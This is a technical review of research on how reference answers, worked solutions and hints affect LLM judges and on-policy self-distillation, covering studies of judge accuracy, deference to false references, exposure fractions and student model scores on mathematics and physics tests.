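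*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reference-guided grading" for giving the judge a reference answer. Judges without a reference are often unreliable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve models rated responses to 5,000 prompts, and their ratings varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale.

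### Weaker judges with privileged information

*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) tested whether privileged information lets a model grade work beyond its own ability. Examples of privileged information include worked solutions, guidelines for rating a particular prompt, earlier human ratings, search results and written descriptions of images.

One of their tests was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. The judge has to pick the response that people preferred. With rating guidelines, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1 to 94.4 per cent. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1 to 88.0 per cent, almost matching Pro without guidelines. The gains may be smaller on other tasks, because the guidelines closely suited this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote some of them from 20 rated responses per category, and the researchers wrote one for the two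 categories with the trickiest prompts.

Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, is a better test of how reference answers affect a judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered each question, and about five people rated which answer was better and by how much. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human rating. The correlation is 1 if the judge and the humans rank the comparisons in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

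| Information given to the judge | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Rating guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The reference answer helped most, and Flash with it did far better than Pro without it. An image description raised Flash's correlation by 0.043 on its own but by only 0.007 once Flash had the reference answer and the guideline, probably because the reference answer already covered the relevant part of the image. The guideline added almost nothing on its own but raised the correlation by 0.079 when Flash already had the reference answer. The value of another piece of information therefore depends on what the judge already has, and a curve through these conditions would change shape if the information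 were added in a different order.

The human raters had the same reference answers as the judges, which may explain some of the agreement between them. A wrong reference could have misled both in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also used 148 olympiad-level mathematics problems from MathOdyssey, of which GPT-4 Turbo could solve only about 10 per cent. Experts compared 136 pairs of solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a correlation of 0.71 with the experts when it had the worked solution, 0.37 higher than without it. Two lighter models, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did better with the worked solution than any judge did without it. This is good evidence that a reference can matter more than the judge's strength.

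The judges may not have needed the working in those solutions. Zhou and colleagues also ran a simple program that checked only the final answers and declared a tie if both were right or both were wrong. It reached 0.60, and only three of the judges with worked solutions beat it. No judge received the final answer without the working, so the experiment can't show how much the working added.

They did cut worked solutions into parts, but gave the parts to the models answering the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each solution into three hints that built towards the answer without revealing it. On a set of mathematics problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro had solved less than 10 per cent of the time, accuracy rose with each hint, from almost zero to about 80 per cent. A judge with the same hints might be able to work out the answer and then compare, though this experiment measured only solving.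 (Distillation researchers have varied how much of a reference solution a scoring model sees when it trains a student.)

Some biases remained when the judge had privileged information. On Vibe-Eval, a preference for longer answers could account for 73 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors without this information and 64 per cent with it. A preference for its own answers could account for 43 per cent of its errors without the information and 46 per cent with it.

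### A reference or the judge's own reasoning

Another way to help a small judge is to let it reason before it gives a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving the judge a reference response, using three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference responses. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in two of RewardBench's four categories, where random choice would score 50.

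| Judge | Chat Hard, no help | Chat Hard, reference | Chat Hard, own reasoning | Reasoning, no help | Reasoning, reference | Reasoning, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.5 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 49.6 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 96.1 |

For the two larger judges, the reference added about 9 points on reasoning tasks, while their own reasoning added about 20. The reference required less computation, about 1.6 times that of the unaided judge, compared with 2.5 to 2.9 times for reasoning. Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some ability, though less than solving the problem. The smallest judge gained nothing from the reference on reasoning tasks, and its accuracy on ordinary chat prompts fell from 64 to 57 per cent.

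The result does not show that weaker judges should generally reason instead of using a reference. Qwen3-4B's score of 96 per cent suggests that it could do most of these tasks once it wrote out its working, but extra thinking may not help a judge with olympiad problems it cannot solve. The reference was also another model's response, so it could be wrong, or could differ from two answers that were both acceptable.

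A judge can probably benefit from both having a reference and analysing the responses before its verdict. Jayarao and colleagues' main results don't include a judge with both kinds of help. But in their published prompts, Zhou and colleagues tell the judge to analyse each response before giving its verdict, and their judges still gained a great deal from the reference.

### Checking the conclusion and checking the argument

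In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon and colleagues tested whether knowing the right answer helps a judge check the steps or only the conclusion. Eight judges marked the 237 physics solutions described earlier, each time with different information about the correct final answer but never with a worked solution.

In one condition, the judge received only the problem and the numbered steps. In another, it also received the correct answer, but the prompt described the answer as unverified and told the judge not to assume it was right. In a third, the prompt certified the same answer as correct and warned that a solution can reach it despite a false step. In the revision condition, the judge saw the verdict it had given without the answer, then received the certified answer and could change the verdict.

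| What the judge had | Mean balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Own first verdict, then certified answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |

About half of the rise in balanced accuracy came from having the answer, and the other half came from being told it was correct. The judges became much better at deciding whether a solution contained an error, but even when they had an answer they were told was correct, they named the right step in only 38.2% of faulty solutions. Unclear labels explain some of the low scores. The judges named the right step in 63.2% of the 19 solutions where both sets of annotations and the final label agreed on the step.

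Accuracy varied more between judges than between conditions. Without the answer, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.844 for the frontier model Fable 5, and several strong judges without the answer beat weaker ones that had it. Yeadon and colleagues did not test how well the judges could solve the questions, but models such as Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B are almost certainly weaker than the three frontier models that wrote the solutions.

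A rule that reads none of the working puts these scores in perspective. Suppose it flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the certified one. It catches all 83 solutions with wrong answers, misses all 24 that reach the right answer through a faulty step, and passes all 130 sound ones:

balanced accuracy = (83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888

The rule's balanced accuracy is well above the judges' mean of 0.796, although the rule can't locate any errors. An evaluator who saw only this score might conclude that the rule was excellent at checking reasoning.

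When judges had the certified answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points on average, and every judge flagged at least 85 per cent of them. Qwen3-32B flagged 96 per cent and Fable 5 flagged 99 per cent, although they differed widely without the answer. A weaker judge that has the certified answer can therefore nearly match a much stronger one at flagging solutions whose final answer is wrong.

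On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the share flagged changed by −0.083, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.196 to +0.030. This gives no evidence of improvement and is too uncertain to establish a decline. There is much clearer evidence that the reference answer helped more on wrong-answer solutions. It did so for all eight judges, by 0.382 on average, with an interval from 0.256 to 0.506.

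Seeing the certified answer also made judges more likely to pass solutions that agreed with it. The share of sound solutions they passed rose overall from 0.655 to 0.757, but the answer did not help them catch faulty arguments with correct conclusions. Among solutions with correct answers, mean balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the certified answer and 0.597 with it.

Judges who had the answer also placed the error too late more often. The share of faulty solutions in which they flagged a step after the first error rose from 0.209 to 0.347, while the share in which they found no error fell from 0.383 to 0.165. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion, but the experiment didn't test this.

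### How serious the hidden errors were

The 24 solutions with right answers and faulty steps are the closest thing in the study to an acceptable output with a bad process behind it. Most of their errors did little damage, however:

- Eight were in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before the end.
- Seven concerned extra claims that the question didn't ask for.
- Seven were mistakes in calculation that left the requested result unchanged.
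- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

In one of the two serious cases, the model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. It reasoned about the wrong quantity, answering "down" because an amplitude decreases. The answer was still right because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency.

The labels count it as a failure when a judge passes a solution whose author had already corrected the mistake, though a user might not object. Exploratory reasoning had also caused the most disagreement in the pilot. The lead author set 16 of the 24 labels. The annotators knew the correct answers, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that looked successful. None of the four kinds of error became easier to detect with the certified answer, but two serious cases are far too few to show how judges would treat serious hidden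 errors in general.

In the revision condition, judges who then saw the certified answer flagged 93.8 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0 per cent of the previously passed solutions with a right answer and a hidden error. They also withdrew some flags. Judges often change their minds just because they are asked again, so Yeadon and colleagues subtracted the withdrawal rate in a control without the answer. Seeing the answer led judges to withdraw an extra 41 per cent of their flags on sound solutions, where withdrawing was right, and an extra 19 per cent on solutions with hidden errors, where it was wrong.

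Stronger judges were generally better at telling correct flags from mistaken ones. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew both kinds at about the same rate, so they seem to have treated a matching answer as enough reason to withdraw a flag. Some of these rates are based on only a few solutions.

### Swapping the certified answer

The comparisons so far involve different groups of solutions, which might differ in other ways. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution exactly the same and gave seven of the judges a false answer that the prompt certified as correct. (They left out Kimi K3 because they couldn't fix its randomness setting.)

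For 82 solutions with wrong answers, judges received the solution's own wrong answer as the certified answer. In the ball problem, this would mean changing the answer key to the distance for a hollow ball. The share of these solutions that judges flagged was 0.659 lower than when they had the true answer and 0.389 lower than when they had no answer.

The false answer made judges pass solutions whose errors they could find without it. In 177 cases, a judge had correctly identified the step with the error when it saw no reference answer. The same judge passed the solution in 2 of these cases after seeing the true answer and in 98 after seeing the false one.

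The reverse test paired each of 50 sound solutions with a wrong certified answer, which another model had given to the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 0.580. Of the 199 new flags, 165 blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of its conclusion, so the judges were reporting errors in reasoning labeled correct. A user could easily mistake such specific criticism for careful checking.

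Strong judges were no better at resisting false reference answers. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no reference answer, but only 19 per cent when it was given a false one that matched the solution's answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 84 to 27 per cent.

This dependence can be rational. If an answer is known to be correct, a solution that reaches it is more likely to be sound, and one that doesn't must contain an error. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge this, but they object to treating the resulting score as a measure of how well the judge checks reasoning. The problems with the 24 hidden-error labels also affect these tests much less, because the main comparison depends on whether the final answer was wrong, and the two sets of annotations agreed on that for 95.6 per cent of solutions.

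False references also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. If a model gave the same wrong answer as the key, a judge would probably accept it.

### When judges follow a false reference and when they ignore it

An earlier study found similar deference to false references on much easier questions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had five recent models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and university textbook questions. The false references contained deliberate changes, such as a reversed sign or a number ten times too large.

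The judges' combined mark differed from the human mark by 12.7 per cent of the available marks without a reference, 8.3 per cent with the true solution and 31.6 per cent with the false one. They often gave almost no marks to correct answers because these didn't match the false solution. The false solution affected their ranking of the answers less. The Spearman correlation between their ranking and the human ranking was 0.849 without a reference, 0.885 with the true solution and 0.772 with the false one. These judges were much stronger than the model they marked, so being able to solve the questions did not prevent them from deferring to the false solution. However, the prompt told them to compare answers strictly with the solution, so they were partly following instructions.

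The same researchers found that reference material can make judges' marks more accurate without improving how they rank the work. When judges of physics essays saw example essays with their marks, their average error fell from 10–25 marks out of 100 to 3–6, but their ranking of the essays still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The examples seem to have taught them what a typical mark looked like. Human markers hardly agreed with each other on the ranking either, so the judges had no consistent human ranking to match.

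Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges often rejected responses that matched a wrong reference answer because they knew the real answer. The researchers asked 13 judges whether responses to factual questions matched a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The correct verdict depended only on the reference, so if the reference and the response named the same wrong racing driver, the judge should have marked the response correct.

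Accuracy fell most on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was an unrelated answer of the same general type. GPT-4o fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B from 96.0 to 36.2 per cent; guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-5 lost only about two points. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6 to 49.3 per cent when it answered directly, but only from 99.0 to 85.2 per cent when it reasoned first. Accuracy hardly changed if the replacement matched what the judge already believed.

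These results may differ partly because some wrong references looked more plausible than others. Judges disregarded plausible wrong answers less often than unrelated ones, and a distance with a misplaced decimal point or another model's answer to a difficult physics question looks plausible. The judge's knowledge probably matters too. A weaker judge that can't solve a problem has no confident answer of its own to compare with the reference, so it is more likely to follow a false reference than to reject it. None of these experiments varied the judge's knowledge and the reference's plausibility separately on the same questions.

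### One step at a time

Yeadon and colleagues also tested judges that saw neither the answer nor the later steps of the solution. For each step, the judge saw the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and had to decide whether the step introduced the first error. A solution counted as flagged if the judge objected to any of its steps.

Judges with no conclusion in view had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for judges that read the whole solution at once. They also located errors exactly less often (0.196 versus 0.261) and missed a larger share of them (0.422 versus 0.383). Judges did best with a certified conclusion, less well with only the model's own conclusion and worst with none, which fits with their relying heavily on how a solution ends.

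However, the procedure also asked for a separate decision at every step, so it does not isolate the effect of hiding the ending. Longer solutions give the judge more chances to reject a sound step, as in the earlier arithmetic on step-by-step marking. Fable 5 still passed 97 per cent of the sound solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed only 18 per cent, but it had passed only 8 per cent when it read them whole.

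Researchers could draw the missing disclosure curve from the step-by-step verdicts by counting a solution as flagged once the judge had objected to any of the first *k* steps, then calculating balanced accuracy for every *k*. Yeadon and colleagues report only the score after the last step, so their results don't show whether accuracy had levelled off by the middle of a solution or was still rising at the end.

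## Distillation experiments that vary how much of a reference solution the scoring model sees

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's output. Researchers have varied how much of a reference solution the teacher sees when it scores, from only the answer to a complete worked solution. The teacher's scores serve as feedback, and researchers then measure how many problems the student can solve. These experiments therefore test whether seeing more of the solution makes the teacher's feedback more useful, which is different from whether it makes the scores more accurate.

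### How on-policy self-distillation works

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to each possible next token. If it trains only on texts that someone else wrote, it gets no feedback on its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the texts and the teacher scores them. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* introduced in 2026, also does without the larger teacher. The same model plays both roles, and the teacher's advantage is that it can read a reference solution. Training on one problem has four steps:

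1. The student reads the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from before training, reads the problem, the reference solution and the attempt up to a certain token. It gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The student gives its own probabilities at the same point, without the reference.
4. The training algorithm makes this comparison at every token of the attempt, then adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

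Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, write the loss for an attempt of *N* tokens as

loss = (1/*N*) × Σₙ KL( *p*_T(· | *x*, *y*\*, *ŷ*₍<ₙ₎) ‖ *p*_S(· | *x*, *ŷ*₍<ₙ₎) )

and average it over problems and attempts. Here *x* is the problem, *y*\* is the reference solution and *ŷ*₍<ₙ₎ is the attempt before token *n*. The teacher's probabilities are *p*_T and the student's are *p*_S. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

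KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × log( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) )

The sum is over every possible next token *v*. The divergence is 0 when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, and it is large when the student assigns little probability to tokens that have high probability under the teacher.

Suppose a student working on the ball problem is about to write the moment of inertia. It gives "two thirds" a probability of 0.7 and "two fifths" 0.3. The teacher has read a physicist's solution and gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Treating each fraction as one token, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training moves the student to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence falls to about 0.23. (In practice, researchers cap the contribution of each possible token, so that a few large disagreements don't dominate.)

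### Why student accuracy is indirect evidence about judges

The teacher and student start as the same model, so the teacher is not a weaker judge in the sense used so far. It resembles one only because it may rely on a solution that it could not have produced. It also never judges the attempt as a whole. When it scores "two fifths" above "two thirds", it is in effect marking "two thirds" as wrong, but nobody measures how often such corrections are right.

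Student accuracy depends on the student as well as on the teacher's scores. A teacher that has read the whole solution may correctly prefer a clever substitution in step 2, but a student that could never think of the substitution may learn little from that preference. An ideal judge never makes worse decisions by reading more, but this result doesn't cover what another model learns from those decisions. So even if students learn less from a better-informed teacher, the teacher's judgement may have improved.

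### Adaptive Teacher Exposure

Han and colleagues questioned the usual practice of showing the teacher the complete reference. They defined an exposure fraction α between 0 and 1 and cut the reference to

truncate(*y*\*, α) = (first ⌊α × *R*⌋ tokens of the reasoning, final answer)

where *R* is the number of tokens in the reference's reasoning. For a ten-step solution to the ball problem with steps of equal length, an exposure of 0.5 shows the teacher the first five steps and the boxed distance. An exposure of 1 is standard OPSD. At 0 the teacher still sees the final answer, so the curve starts from an answer key and cannot show what the answer itself contributes.

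They trained Qwen3-1.7B three times at each exposure of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Half exposure gave the best result. They describe it as consistently better than full exposure, but the reported scores, 57.44 and 57.20 per cent, differ by only 0.24 percentage points.

That difference is too small to support the claim. Each score comes from 12 attempts at each of 30 problems, so one more correct attempt out of 360 would add 0.28 points, more than the whole gap. The full-exposure score also equals the one Han and colleagues copied from the original OPSD paper for their main comparison, so it may come from another group's training run. They also reported the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on each benchmark, which means they used the test to choose the model.

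Other groups' results for standard OPSD on the same model and test give an idea of the noise. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.22 per cent from one run, and *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 53.80 per cent over three runs. The groups selected checkpoints differently, but the 3.4-point gap between their results is 14 times the gap between half and full exposure.

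Han and colleagues also found that the teacher and student disagreed more as the teacher saw more of the reference solution. They interpret this as a sign that the teacher's targets move beyond what the student can absorb. But disagreement should rise somewhat for any teacher that uses what it reads. For an ideal predictor, the average divergence between its predictions with and without a text equals the information the text carries about the next token, which can't fall as the text gets longer. Tian and colleagues found that complete solutions caused the largest initial divergence at all three model sizes they tested but produced the best students at only one.

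The best exposure also depended on difficulty, falling from 1 for easy problems to 0.5 for medium ones and 0 for hard ones. This would fit the idea that a student can't use detailed feedback on a problem far beyond its ability. But the test had only 30 problems, so each group must be small, and Han and colleagues warn against concluding that the bare answer is always best for hard problems.

### Letting a controller choose the exposure

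If the best exposure changes during training, a fixed value will be wrong some of the time. Han and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the exposure. The network receives six statistics about the training run, such as the recent loss and the student's confidence, and outputs a probability distribution over exposures. The training program draws one value, uses it for several updates and then monitors the next 20 updates. The network gets a higher reward if the student's loss fell over that period and the teacher still gave high probability to the reference solution.

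| How the exposure was set | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Always full | 57.20 |
| Always half | 57.44 |
| At random | 54.94 |
| Controller, rewarded for the next update only | 52.22 |
| Controller, rewarded over a short delay | 56.11 |
| Controller, rewarded over a longer period | 58.06 |
| Controller, complete reward | 59.17 |

The complete controller beat full exposure by two points here. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition), it led by 0.95 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2.05 with the 4-billion and 2.33 with the 8-billion. These margins are also against copied baselines, but the lead at all three sizes makes some real benefit plausible.

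It is unclear where the benefit comes from. If half and full exposure are equally good, choosing between them should not matter much, yet choosing at random lost more than two points and a controller trained with a poor reward lost five. Perhaps frequent changes in the teacher's targets disrupt training, and the good controller avoids this by settling on a stable middle range. Some of these differences could also be due to chance.

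### Partial references in other experiments

Later experiments also compared complete references with shortened ones. Tian and colleagues trained students with the complete solution, with only the answer, and in one case with the first 10 per cent of the solution plus the answer. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) used a long reasoning trace as the reference and cut it after its opening. Unlike Han and colleagues, they also removed the final answer.

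Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, instead hid tokens at random throughout the solution. In the table, the scores from Tian and colleagues and from Saadi and Wang are averages over the same three competitions, while those from Zhang and colleagues are for 384 problems of the same kind as the training problems.

| Experiment | What the teacher saw | Student's score (%) | Score with the complete reference (%) |
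|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Answer only | 42.13 | 43.89 |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 63.61 | 63.43 |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | First 10% and answer | 63.89 | 63.43 |
| Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Answer only | 66.76 | 66.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | First 6% or so, no answer | 82.42 | 82.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | First 11% or so, no answer | 82.03 | 82.62 |
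| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | First 17% or so, no answer | 81.51 | 82.62 |
| Saadi and Wang, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Random 60% of tokens | 40.3 | 40.1 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the scores differ by little more than a point, and the differences go in both directions. The exception is Tian and colleagues' smallest student, which averaged 1.76 points lower across three competitions with the answer alone. On AIME 2024, the only test in Han and colleagues' sweep, the same student scored slightly higher with the answer alone (57.78 against 57.22). A sweep on one competition can therefore give the opposite result from an average of three.

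Most of these rows come from single training runs, and the margin of error for Zhang and colleagues' comparisons is nearly two points either way. A fuller reference could easily produce small gains that don't show up in the table, but large gains are unlikely, at least for these models and subjects.

Showing the teacher several partial versions of the reference may help more than choosing the right amount to hide. Saadi and Wang had the teacher score each attempt four times, each time with a different random part of the reference hidden, and trained the student on the average of the four sets of probabilities. When 40 per cent was hidden, using four versions instead of one raised the DeepSeek model's score from 40.3 to 41.2. With four versions, scores stayed between 40.9 and 41.5 for every hidden share they tried.

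A similar method, AVSD, combines three teachers, which see the complete solution, part of it, and only the answer, respectively. Zhao and colleagues found that AVSD beat standard OPSD by 1.1 points with Qwen3-4B. Saadi and Wang found that it trailed by 1.4 points on the same three competitions. Because results differ this much between groups, a one-point advantage in a single paper is weak evidence.

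### How much the student learns without any reference

A flat curve could mean that a small part of the reference is enough for the teacher, or that the reference contributes almost nothing and the student improves for some other reason. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues trained students whose teacher had no reference.

A student can still learn from such a teacher. Qwen3 models can answer directly or, in thinking mode, write a long reasoning trace first. In the usual OPSD recipe, the student answers directly during training while the teacher scores in thinking mode, so the two give different probabilities even if they receive the same text.

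Zhang and colleagues built a set of 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six correct reference solutions that vary in detail but end with the same answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each kind of solution and tested it in thinking mode.

| What the teacher saw | Mean length (tokens) | Gain over the untrained model (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 | 0.20 to 3.47 |
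| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 | 0.07 to 3.32 |
| Correct answer | 13 | 2.41 | 0.86 to 3.99 |
| Gist of the method | 76 | 2.15 | 0.26 to 4.04 |
| Key points | 284 | 2.80 | 0.72 to 4.88 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 | 1.54 to 4.73 |
| Summary of the trace | 841 | 2.54 | 0.71 to 4.43 |
| Complete trace | 4,916 | 2.38 | 0.91 to 3.86 |

Training without a reference produced three quarters of the gain from training with the complete trace. The polished solution added 1.30 points to the gain without a reference (interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this difference was not significant after correcting for six comparisons. With this model, a longer prefix could add little, so the flat curves in the earlier table don't show that the teacher had already got everything useful from a short one.

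The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model had failed in all four direct attempts but solved 62 per cent of the time in thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that training mostly helps the model use abilities it already has.

The reference helped more with another model, SmolLM3-3B. Halfway through training, using the complete trace gave a score two points higher than using no reference. By the end, every student scored below the untrained model, though the drop was smaller with the complete trace.

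### When the wrong solution teaches more than the right one

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them without thinking mode. They varied whether the teacher used thinking mode and whether it saw the correct solution, a solution to a different problem, or no solution. The table gives the trained models' average scores on four mathematics tests after training on mathematics problems.

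| Student | Untrained | Direct teacher, correct solution | Direct teacher, other problem's solution | Thinking teacher, correct solution | Thinking teacher, no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.2 | 37.3 | 44.5 | 57.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.3 | 24.4 | 34.3 | 36.1 | 32.0 |

When the teacher used thinking mode, giving it the correct solution improved the two smaller students' scores by 9.0 and 4.1 points but did not help the largest student. The benefit disappeared when students trained on science questions, and the smallest student did better on all three science tests when its teacher had no solution.

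When the teacher answered directly, using the solution to a different problem as the reference led to scores seven to ten points higher than using the correct solution, at every size. Without a reference, a direct teacher would start out identical to the student and provide no training signal, so the initial differences must come from the added prompt text. That text includes an instruction to explore different approaches and backtrack if necessary. Perhaps an irrelevant solution lets the teacher follow this instruction, while a correct one draws it towards a single short route. Shrestha and Tessier did not test this explanation.

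Two other groups found the opposite. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a polished solution or a list of key points with one from another problem, accuracy fell by about two points. Zhao and colleagues found a drop of 2.6 points when they swapped the solution outlines their teacher saw. The teacher's mode may explain part of this disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues used a teacher in thinking mode throughout.

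Shrestha and Tessier trained only one student per condition, but gaps of seven to ten points at three sizes are unlikely to be pure chance. Comparisons between their direct and thinking teachers are less reliable, because they applied a repetition penalty only when testing students of direct teachers.

Most of the very large apparent gains over the untrained models came from teaching them to reason at length when thinking mode was off. When Shrestha and Tessier tested Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, the untrained model averaged 62.5 per cent on the three competitions. Students of a thinking teacher averaged 64.5 per cent when the teacher saw the correct solution and 64.4 per cent when it did not, so the solution added almost nothing.

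### Hints and outlines in place of the solution

Researchers can describe a solution more abstractly instead of shortening it. Tian and colleagues had a large model rewrite each solution in three ways, none of which is meant to reveal the answer. One problem is to order 2³⁰⁰⁹, 3²⁰⁰⁶ and 5¹⁰⁰³, and the complete solution is to rewrite them as 8¹⁰⁰³, 9¹⁰⁰³ and 5¹⁰⁰³ and compare the bases. The "named strategy" is an instruction to the teacher to use the power-of-a-power rule to get a common exponent. The "framing" is only a suggestion to use a common form in which one attribute varies, and the "category" is a statement that the problem is about ordering exponential terms.

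At 4 billion parameters, students whose teacher saw only the category scored an average of 0.96 points higher over three training runs than students whose teacher saw the complete solution. The difference was 0.49 points at 8 billion parameters, and there was none at 1.7 billion. The category averaged 18 tokens and the solution 657. The advantage is small, but it appeared in all three runs at both larger sizes, which makes it more convincing than most results in this area.

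Shrestha and Tessier's hints did far worse. On AIME 2024, their 8-billion-parameter student scored 31.1 per cent when a direct teacher saw an abstract hint and 61.1 per cent when it saw the complete solution. The student scored 66.7 per cent when the teacher saw only the final answer, so showing the teacher less does not by itself explain the low score. Their prompt called the hint a "reference solution" and told the teacher to derive "the same final answer", although the hint contained no answer. Tian and colleagues used a thinking teacher and wording that suited each kind of hint. When they used the same wording for every reference, hints still beat complete solutions by 1.0 to 2.3 points, so the teacher's mode may matter more than the wording.

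Zhao and colleagues replaced the solution with an outline that lists the starting information, the goal, the constraints and what each step changes. For the ball problem, one entry might give "conserve energy" as the operation and the speed at the table's edge as the result. Average scores rose from 41.1 to 43.1 per cent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 61.7 to 64.3 for the one with 4 billion and from 63.6 to 65.4 for the one with 8 billion.

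The order of the steps seemed to matter. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 2.1 points lower when the outline kept every step but scrambled their order, and only 0.7 points lower when the outline lost its headings and layout.

However, these gains depend on how the researchers chose checkpoints. The main results use a separate checkpoint for each competition. When Zhao and colleagues instead picked one checkpoint per method for all three competitions, the outline's advantage over the complete solution was −0.7, 0.0 and +0.7 points at the three sizes.

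### How a complete solution can mislead the teacher

A reference solution shows only one way to solve a problem. A student might solve the ball problem with forces and torques while the physicist's solution uses energy. A teacher given the energy solution may assign low probability to a valid torque equation.

Saadi and Wang measured how much the teacher's probabilities depend on which correct solution it sees. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they kept the student's attempt fixed and showed the teacher one correct solution, then another. The probabilities could differ sharply. In one example, the teacher's five most likely next tokens under the first solution included only one of its five most likely under the second. Averaging the probabilities over four partly hidden versions of each solution made the two sets more similar on 80.4 per cent of the problems.

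Lower sensitivity to the choice of reference solution doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate, since a teacher that ignored the reference would show no sensitivity at all. But a judge with a complete solution could also mistake a different route for an error.

Students can also pick up habits that make sense only for a model that sees a reference solution. Zhao and colleagues counted how often trained students referred to a solution, answer key or hint that they had not received. On new problems, students did this in 2.2 per cent of responses after training with complete solutions and in 0.4 per cent after training with outlines.

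### Harm to models that already reason at length

The gains so far come mostly from students that answered directly during training. Kaur and colleagues reported in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) that the method can make models worse when they already reason at length. They suggested that a teacher given the solution has no uncertainty to resolve, so it trains the student to check and correct itself less.

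Zhang and colleagues reproduced the harm by letting the student write long thinking-mode attempts during training, while keeping the problems, references and tests the same. Qwen3-1.7B, which had improved on the untrained model, now did worse than it whether the teacher saw the bare answer, the polished solution or the complete trace. SmolLM3-3B also did worse than its untrained version with the complete trace, the only one of the three they tried with it in this setting. Because even the bare answer caused a loss, showing the teacher less of the reasoning is not enough to prevent the harm.

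The researchers found less support for the proposed explanation. Teachers that saw a reference solution did lower the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", but they also did so in direct attempts, where students improved. When the researchers removed or reduced the training signal at those words in direct attempts, students used them about as often as before and did not become more accurate.

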